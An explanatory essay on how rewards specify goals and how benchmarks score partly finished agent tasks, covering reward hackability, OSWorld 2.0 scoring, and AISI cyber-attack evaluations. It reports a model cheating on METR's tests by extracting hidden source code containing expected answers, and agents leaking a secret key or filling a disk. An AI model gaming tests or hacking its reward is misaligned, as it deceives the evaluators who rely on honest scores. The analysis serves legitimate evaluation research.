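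Rewards alone don't determine how an agent should rank its options until someone specifies how to combine them over time. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 4 now or 10 after ten more steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 10 is worth about 9.0 now, so the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth about 3.5, so the agent should take the 4.

A goal's form can still make it easier to pursue. Abel and Ho give the example of a person who wants to eat out less, which is close in meaning to wanting to cook at home more. The second version is easier to plan for because she can start by thinking of a dish.

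### One carton and one loaf

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some reward. Abel and colleagues tested a version of it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step.

Suppose a robot passes two shops and buys either milk or bread at each. The designer wants one carton and one loaf, in either order. The state records only which shop the robot is in, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers: m₁ and b₁ for milk and bread at the first shop, and m₂ and b₂ at the second. The two good plans are worth m₁ + b₂ and b₁ + m₂, and the two bad ones m₁ + m₂ and b₁ + b₂. But

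(m₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + m₂) = (m₁ + m₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

Whatever the four numbers are, the two good plans together have the same total as the two bad ones, so they can't both score higher than both bad plans. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

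Suppose an agent picks two items in turn, each a carton or a loaf, and the designer wants at least one carton. Three of the four possible plans are acceptable. No Markov reward can rank those three equally and the fourth lower, because any Markov reward that makes the three equal makes all four equal. A reward of 1 per carton ranks every acceptable plan above two loaves, but it also ranks two cartons above one, which the designer didn't ask for.

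A reward also can't express a preference about situations that never arise. If a designer wants the robot to stop in a fire, but no fire ever breaks out in its environment, a robot that would stop and one that wouldn't earn the same return.

These cases aren't rare. In small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment, or reports that none exists.

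Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions. They start from a person's preferences among histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. Four of the conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. She can compare any two gambles, her preferences don't go in circles, mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers, and between a better and a worse outcome there is always a break-even chance. The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken her preference between them, by a factor γ that can depend on the step, but may not reverse it. A Markov reward r exists exactly when the worth u of a history has the form

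u(a step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

and this is possible if and only if her preferences meet all five conditions.

The shopping task violates the fifth condition because an earlier purchase reverses the preference for the next one. After buying milk, the robot should prefer bread at the next shop, and after buying bread, it should prefer milk. If a person's preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward can still represent them, but it has to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then how much that step changes the value of the history so far.

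Some goals fail the first four conditions, and remembering the past doesn't fix this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that rewards leave out goals whose values a person can't compare or trade off. Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits can also create such failures. A designer who wants to maximize one reward while keeping the average of a second above a limit can prefer one gamble to another, then reverse her preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

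### Letting a subgoal count only if the end follows

In the shopping task, the designer can solve the problem by also recording in the state what the robot bought at the first shop, and giving a reward of 1 for the purchase that completes the pair.

A reward machine organizes such a memory. It has a small number of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and pays a reward on each move. Abel and Ho mention reward machines as a common way to represent goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "first the checkpoint, then the exit". They class such goals as more expressive than Markov rewards. The following machine gives 4 extra points for the checkpoint, but only to an agent that goes on to the exit:

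| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint not reached | Agent enters the checkpoint | Checkpoint reached | 0 |
| Checkpoint not reached | Agent reaches the exit | Finished | 10 |
| Checkpoint reached | Agent reaches the exit | Finished | 14 |

A run that stops at the checkpoint earns nothing. If the designer changed the 14 to 10, the checkpoint would be at most a means to the exit. If she changed the 10 to 0 and kept the 14, the exit would count only for an agent that had reached the checkpoint.

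If the agent's own state includes the machine's, the reward is Markov again.

Because the agent earns nothing before the exit, it may learn as slowly as the robot that earns nothing until the chest opens. The designer can speed up learning by assigning potentials to the machine's states, much as the potential in the flag task depended on how many flags the agent had collected. She also needs a reliable way to detect the events, which is easy for a checkpoint but hard for something like "the model has understood the problem".

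### Four rewards in one corridor

An observer who sees only behaviour has to work backwards from the ranking's top end, because a good agent shows her its best policy and little else. Consider four rewards for the same course:

- Exit only: the agent earns 10 for the exit.
- Repaid bonus: it also earns 4 on entering the checkpoint and loses the 4 on leaving or stopping there.
- Kept bonus: it also earns 4 the first time it enters the checkpoint, and keeps it.
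- Conditional bonus: it earns 14 for the exit if it has been to the checkpoint and 10 if it hasn't.

The table shows what the best policy does under each reward on three versions of the course. Where the agent has a choice, the table gives the return from its choice first and the return from the alternative second.

| | Corridor runs through the checkpoint | Checkpoint is a detour costing 1 | Exit is locked, and reaching the checkpoint costs 1 |
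| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit only | Walks through to the exit | Skips it (10 against 9) | Stays put (0 against −1) |
| Repaid bonus | Walks through to the exit | Skips it (10 against 9) | Stays put (0 against −1) |
| Kept bonus | Walks through to the exit | Takes it (13 against 10) | Goes there (3 against 0) |
| Conditional bonus | Walks through to the exit | Takes it (13 against 10) | Stays put (0 against −1) |

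In the corridor, all four agents behave identically. The observer can't even tell whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the checkpoint. An agent that lost 5 points there would still walk through, since it would end up with 5 points instead of 0.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the data equally well, however much data there is. They work out exactly which rewards fit each kind of data. Suppose an observer knows every optimal action in every state. She can assign any value to each state, then choose rewards so that an action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows equals the state's assigned value if the action is optimal, and is lower if it is not. Every reward function built this way fits what she knows. If she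 sees only the states an optimal agent visits, even more rewards fit.

An observer can learn more about a reward from an imperfect agent than from a perfect one. Suppose an agent sometimes takes the worse option, but does so less often as the gap between the options grows, following the same rule assumed for people choosing between clips. On the course with the detour, it would visit the checkpoint about 95 per cent of the time with the kept bonus, where the detour gains 3, and about 27 per cent of the time with the exit-only reward, where the detour loses 1. An observer who knew the rule could work out the size of the bonus from how often the agent took the detour. A perfect agent would take the detour every time for any kept bonus above 1.

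All of this assumes that the agent is trying to maximize some reward and knows its surroundings. An agent that passed through the checkpoint out of habit would also take the detour, and the observer would wrongly infer that its reward includes a bonus for reaching the checkpoint.

### Changing the course and asking the designer

The ambiguity matters only if the next agent will work on a different course, because any of the four rewards produces the right behaviour in the same corridor. Changing the course can also reduce the ambiguity. An agent with the kept bonus takes any detour with a penalty below 4. If an agent takes a detour with a penalty of 3 and refuses one with a penalty of 5, its bonus is between 3 and 5. Locking the exit then shows whether the agent still goes to the checkpoint when it can't leave.

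An agent behaves the same way under the exit-only reward, the repaid bonus, and a version of either with all rewards and costs doubled, so its behavior can't show which one it is following. This ambiguity is harmless because all of these rewards specify the same goal.

Another ambiguity can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to the checkpoint half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The rewards for these two outcomes could be 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. Each pair averages 2, so all three produce the same behaviour. On a new course where the action always leads to the checkpoint, it would be worth 4, 0 or 2 respectively. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, if the reward may depend on where an action leads, then for many kinds of data the learned reward for an action could be anything once the odds of its outcomes have changed. An observer can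 therefore learn a reward that works perfectly in simulation but is useless on a robot whose wheels slip slightly more.

A designer can also answer questions about runs that no good agent would produce. If she prefers a run that reaches the checkpoint and stops to one that never leaves the start, when neither incurs a penalty, her preference fits the kept bonus and rules out the other three rewards. Asking her to choose between gambles can show how much the checkpoint is worth. With the kept bonus, she would be indifferent between a certainty of reaching the checkpoint but going no further and a 40 per cent chance of reaching the exit by a route that avoids the checkpoint. With the conditional bonus, she would prefer any chance of the exit, however small.

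Answers to enough questions of this kind determine the reward for every step the agent can reach, apart from its scale and any bonuses that are later deducted. Rankings of runs without probabilities reveal less, since they give only the order. Both results assume that the designer can answer unlimited questions and that her preferences follow a reward. In practice, she may never have thought about a run that stops at the checkpoint, or may favour it because she believes the exit is close. Her answers are evidence only of what she intends, so finding out what a trained agent pursues still requires changing the course and watching the agent.

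### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward usually has particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore propose that an agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true reward (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018).

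Suppose a designer wrote the kept bonus, and the agent thinks it equally likely that she cares only about the exit or that she also values the checkpoint, as the reward is written. Suppose also that the exit-only reward was her only alternative. The bonus is no evidence of her intention if she wrote it for the corridor, where both rewards produce the same behaviour, but it is evidence that she values the checkpoint if she wrote it for the course with the detour. Under the same rule for imperfect choices, a designer who cared only about the exit would have written the bonus for that course 27 per cent of the time, since it leads to behaviour worth 9 by her standard instead of 10. One who valued the checkpoint would have written it 95 per cent of the time. The probability that she values the checkpoint therefore rises from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or about 78 per cent.

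An agent trained in the corridor still assigns equal probability to the two possible goals when it later meets the detour. Taking the detour is worth 9 if she cares only about the exit and 13 if she also values the checkpoint, while skipping it is worth 10 either way. The detour is better on average, but an agent that plans for the worst case would skip it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that risk-averse planning in new environments can reduce side effects and reward hacking.

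This kind of caution needs a common zero point for both intentions, because a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards. Subtracting 10 from every return under the second intention leaves its meaning unchanged. But the detour is then worth 9 under the first intention and 3 under the second, while skipping it is worth 10 and 0, so the worst case now favours the detour. Comparing losses avoids this problem. Taking the detour loses at most 1 point, and skipping it at most 3, so an agent that minimises its largest possible loss would take the detour. The answer still depends on treating a point under one intention as equal to a point under the other.

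*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the algorithm combines them as evidence about a single true reward. In the example, she could write one reward for the corridor, one for the detour and one for the locked exit without making them consistent. However, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

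### When a gain by the proxy is a loss by the true reward

The agent may not need the designer's exact ranking, as long as it never improves by its own reward while getting worse by hers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

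J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner. In this example, a proxy can safely leave out rooms only if their combined value is no greater than the value of each room it still rewards.

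If the designer cares only about the exit, the kept bonus is hackable on the course with the detour, because switching from the direct route to the detour raises the proxy return from 10 to 13 but lowers the true return from 10 to 9. In the corridor, the agent can stay put, stop at the checkpoint or reach the exit. These options have true returns of 0, 0 and 10 and proxy returns of 0, 4 and 14, so the two rewards never rank two options in opposite orders.

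That changes if the agent can act at random. Suppose one policy always stops at the checkpoint, and another reaches the exit in one run out of five and otherwise stays put. The proxy gives them 4 and 2.8, while the true reward gives them 0 and 2. The pair of rewards is then hackable even in the corridor, because the proxy scores guaranteed partial progress higher than a 20 per cent chance of success.

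Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is indifferent between all policies. The same holds when considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy or nearly free of randomness. They also prove that, with a finite number of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them somewhat differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line.

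Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarantee that a repaired reward is unhackable over a set of only two policies, the agent's final policy and the reference policy. This is far weaker than a guarantee for every policy the agent might have learned.

The definition is strict, as its creators admit. It counts a pair of policies even if no agent would ever move from one to the other in training. It also treats both directions alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. In the corridor, an agent that fully optimizes the kept bonus still reaches the exit. Hackability means only that a proxy could mislead, so experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

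A wrong model of the environment can also reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to agents that plan with such a model. An agent with the right reward may prefer the worse of two policies because its model is wrong. For any such pair, some wrong reward would produce the same preference, so an observer who sees only that the agent chose the worse policy can't tell whether its reward or its model was wrong. Restricting the agent to a few policies offers less protection here, since there may be no useful model that avoids such reversals.

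A reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to everything its designer cares about, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues advise against treating a learned reward as a specification to optimize. They recommend using it to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then testing that policy before deploying it.

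## How should an evaluator score an agent that gets part of the way?

When developers test an agent before deploying it, many runs end with the task partly done. For example, a robot comes home from the shop without the milk, or a program fills in an expense claim but never submits it. Even if the scores for these runs aren't used in training, people use them to choose between agents. Two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

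### From all or nothing to a share of the milestones

The simplest rule gives an agent 1 if it meets every requirement of a task and 0 otherwise. The average over many tasks is the agent's completion rate. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objected that this rule treats an agent that nearly finishes the same as one that barely starts. On hard tasks, most models have completion rates near zero, so the rates hardly distinguish one model from another.

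They therefore divided tasks into subgoals and scored the share that the agent met:

progress = the highest value of (subgoals met / all subgoals) in any state reached so far

For example, an agent that has to put a clean egg in a microwave must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. When it opens the fridge, its progress rises from 0 to 0.25.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted to give credit for progress but still strongly favour agents that finish. Their benchmark has 175 tasks set in a simulated software company, and each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. The score is a mixture:

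partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 9 points out of 10 scores 0.45, and the last point raises its score to 1. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3 per cent. Based on these figures, it earned about 48 per cent of the points on an average task, and about 26 per cent on the tasks it didn't complete.

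Later benchmarks use other variants. In *AgencyBench* (2026), an agent passes a task if it gets at least 60 per cent of the available score. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) includes a measure of an agent's best progress in k attempts at each task.

Even the simple share of work completed can be calculated in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) groups the steps it checks into checkpoints and reports three partial scores as well as the completion rate. Suppose one checkpoint has 2 steps and another has 8, and an agent gets both of the 2 right but only 4 of the 8. It scores 0.5 if the evaluator counts only perfect checkpoints, 0.75 if she averages the two checkpoints' shares of correct steps, and 0.6 if she pools all ten steps.

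### Two agents on a 32-step task

Suppose a task has 32 steps, each a milestone. A steady agent always stops after step 30. An erratic agent completes the task in half its runs and stops after step 8 in the rest.

| Scoring rule | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 0 | 0.50 |
| Share of milestones | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Half for milestones, half for finishing | 0.47 | 0.56 |
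| Pass at 60 per cent of milestones | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best share of milestones in four attempts | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The steady agent wins under two of the rules and the erratic agent under the other three. The erratic agent wins on the mixed score only if finishing counts for more than about 38 per cent of it. With four attempts, the erratic agent has a 15 in 16 chance of finishing at least once, so its best result is usually perfect.

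The rules measure different things, so neither ranking is wrong in itself. If the steady agent has to continue alone, it gains nothing from reaching step 30. But its work may be very useful if a person can take over and do the last two steps.

### How small errors build up

Long tasks make the two kinds of score diverge. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and its run ends at the first mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ, and the average number of steps it completes is p + p² + … + pⁿ. For 32 steps, this gives:

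| Reliability per step | Average share of steps completed | Runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27% | 3% |
| 97% | 63% | 38% |
| 99% | 85% | 72% |

An agent that is 97 per cent reliable at each step still fails most of its runs. The table also shows why researchers like partial credit. As reliability rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the agent's error rate halves and the share of steps it completes more than doubles, but its completion rate stays close to zero and only then rises steeply. Someone who watched only the completion rate might think that a new ability had appeared suddenly.

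Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that allows a rough comparison. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

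Under the simple model, an agent that averages 16 steps should finish about 22 per cent of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, which would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. A few difficult steps probably stopped it repeatedly, though ten runs are too few to be sure. The averages also exaggerate the gap between the two agents' failed runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16.

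### Reading 20.6 and 72.6 per cent on the same benchmark

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In the original tests, published in June, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. A reader could easily conclude that agents had gone from finishing a fifth of such tasks to nearly three-quarters in three months.

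The two numbers measure different things on different sets of tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| Scoring rule | Full completion | Partial score |
| Tasks | All 108 | The 82 that work without internet access |
| Edition of the benchmark | June 2026 | August 2026 |

Opus 4.8's own partial score was 54.8 per cent, so changing the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two figures. The other 18 points combine any improvement in the models with the effects of changing the tasks and edition.

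OpenAI doesn't give a completion rate for Astra, but results from other systems suggest what it might be. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2 per cent on the offline tasks, close to Astra's, and completed 34.7 per cent of them. The paper's own system, before it had practised in the environment, had a partial score of 72.0 per cent and completed 37.8 per cent.

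Two scores calculated by the same rule may still not be comparable, because tools and graders vary too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, while most of the official baselines worked only through the graphical interface. It also used a Qwen model to grade the tasks that need judgment and to play the user, whereas XLANG Lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

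The scoring rule has reversed rankings on this benchmark even when one team ran both agents. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5 per cent against 48.9), but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0. A separate analysis of one run per model helps to explain this. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19 per cent of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31 per cent, so GPT-5.5 made some progress more often but completed a smaller share of the tasks on which it made progress. However, no model in that analysis completed more than 14 per cent of the tasks, so its Opus 4.7 run was weaker than the one in the ranking.

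Zhu and colleagues' results show that the choice of scoring rule can change which system ranks first. Their system lets open models explore an environment and keep notes before the test, and they say it outperforms GPT-6. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, it does have a higher partial score than Astra, 84.8 per cent against 82.3. But Astra completed 52.2 per cent of the 67 tasks and their system 50.7 per cent, a difference of one task. These margins are too small to establish which system is better under either rule.

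Opus 4.8's two scores also show that its successes clustered in some tasks, contrary to the simple model of independent steps. A task in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints on average. If the agent had passed each one independently with a probability of 54.8 per cent, it would almost never have passed all of them. Instead, it completed a fifth of the tasks and averaged about 43 per cent on the rest.

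GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. This pattern could come from errors that build up over many steps, or from harder steps in the longer tasks.

### Milestones without progress, and progress without milestones

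Like a written reward, a list of milestones can differ from what its designer wants. In AgentBoard's egg task, opening the fridge earns a quarter of the credit before the agent has touched an egg. AgentBoard also uses the highest progress reached as the score, so an agent that cleans the egg and then loses it keeps its credit.

Some milestones only check that an action took place. Xu and colleagues include checkpoints for visiting a web address or using a tool, which an agent can pass without learning anything from the page. XLANG Lab describes a different loophole, in which a task asks for the shortest walking route but the scorer checks only the places along the way, so an agent can earn credit for a driving route. The lab looked for such gaps by having coding agents write adversarial tests and having people inspect the runs of several strong models.

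*WebArena-Pro* (2026) counts a requirement as failed if any requirement it depends on has failed. Suppose an agent has to find the right invoice, calculate the tax on it, enter the tax in a form and, separately, notify a colleague. If it uses the wrong invoice but does everything else correctly, a plain count might give it 3 out of 4. Under the dependency rule it gets 1 out of 4, for notifying the colleague. This removes credit for careful work on the wrong thing, but the score no longer shows that the agent can calculate tax.

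Subgoal scores can also be too low when an agent finds a good route that its evaluator didn't foresee. An agent that finds a clean egg on the counter has no reason to open the fridge, even if opening it is a subgoal. Ma and colleagues edited about 5 per cent of their problems so that every goal had only one sequence of subgoals. This makes the scores fairer on those problems, but an evaluator can't edit the world an agent will work in. XLANG Lab instead checks only the final state of the computer, so the agent can take any route there. But an agent that reads all the right documents and stops before writing anything down may get no credit for its reading.

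Checks on the final state can still reject valid work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3 per cent of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 per cent of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its result, and in 4.7 per cent the task was impossible or broken. One agent correctly listed the five books that a forum recommended and was still marked as failing. Another had to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. Because the audit covered only runs scored as failures, it can't show how often the benchmarks passed bad work.

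Checks that wrongly reject good work lower scores more under an all-or-nothing rule than under partial credit. Suppose each of 27 checks wrongly rejects good work 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A perfect run would lose 1 per cent of its partial score on average, but would count as a failure about 24 per cent of the time. A low completion rate can therefore result from checker errors as well as the agent's own failures, especially if the task has many checkpoints.

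### Reaching the end by cheating

An all-or-nothing rule avoids the question of how much each milestone is worth, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as reaching the end. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

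| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

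Whether cheating counts as success affects Sol's rank as well as its score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that METR had earlier measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sol scores below that figure if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. The suite also measures this range poorly, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer.

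### Scores for users and researchers

Someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the work needs the completion rate. A half-filled expense claim won't be reimbursed, and an almost correct one may be worse than none, because the user has to find the mistake before she can fix it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the completion rate for its main OSWorld 2.0 chart and keeps the partial score alongside it.

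Partial credit also doesn't measure the damage an agent causes along the way. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a software project as asked but published a secret access key with it. Another saw that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. An agent that did nothing would have earned less partial credit but left the user better off. The lab reports such side effects separately.

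Partial results are more useful when a person can easily check the work and continue from it. Their value then depends on how long it would take to finish, which the share of milestones reached indicates only roughly. Two missing steps out of 32 might be a signature and a click, or the two parts of the task that need an expert. A pass mark of 60 per cent makes sense for work whose quality comes in degrees, like the design of a web page, but not for a bank transfer. The best result from several attempts is relevant only to someone who can make several attempts and recognize the best one.

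Milestones are more useful to a researcher who wants to improve an agent, since they can show where it goes wrong if there are enough of them in the right places. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticizes TheAgentCompany because its tasks often have fewer than three checkpoints, each worth many points. A failed run then doesn't show whether the agent couldn't open the file, miscalculated or delivered the result in the wrong form. The paper uses three to five checkpoints per task to separate these cases.

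But partial scores don't always distinguish models better. On OSWorld 2.0, the strong agents' partial scores ranged from about 41 to 55 per cent, while their completion rates ranged from 8 to 21 per cent. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only 5 points higher, but it completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 13.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues' argument for measuring progress applies best where nearly every completion rate is zero. Once agents regularly get halfway, completion rates often distinguish them better.

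### Half of a cyberattack

A wrong score has different consequences when the task is harmful. A company that overestimates its office assistant wastes some money, but a safety evaluator who underestimates a model's ability to attack computer networks may let it be released without enough protection. She has reason to take partial success seriously, because a human attacker could do the steps the model can't, and some of the harm, such as stolen passwords, may come long before the last step. The model may also complete more steps with more computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

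AISI's tests show how quickly a failing result can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10, up from 3. April's completion rate of zero was accurate, but it was a badly misleading guide to what the model would soon be able to do.

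A model that completes half the steps may be less than half as dangerous as one that completes them all, because it may have completed only the easy half, such as listing the machines on a network. AISI also gives the model access to the network from the start, has nobody defending the network, and doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. Even completing every step therefore shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network.

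A safety evaluator learns more from which step stopped the model than from the average number of steps it completed. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network part of Cooling Tower, so, as AISI noted, its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. An evaluator could test that separately by starting the model just past the point where it got stuck. If it then finished the attack, an attacker who could get through the office network without its help could already have used it for the rest.
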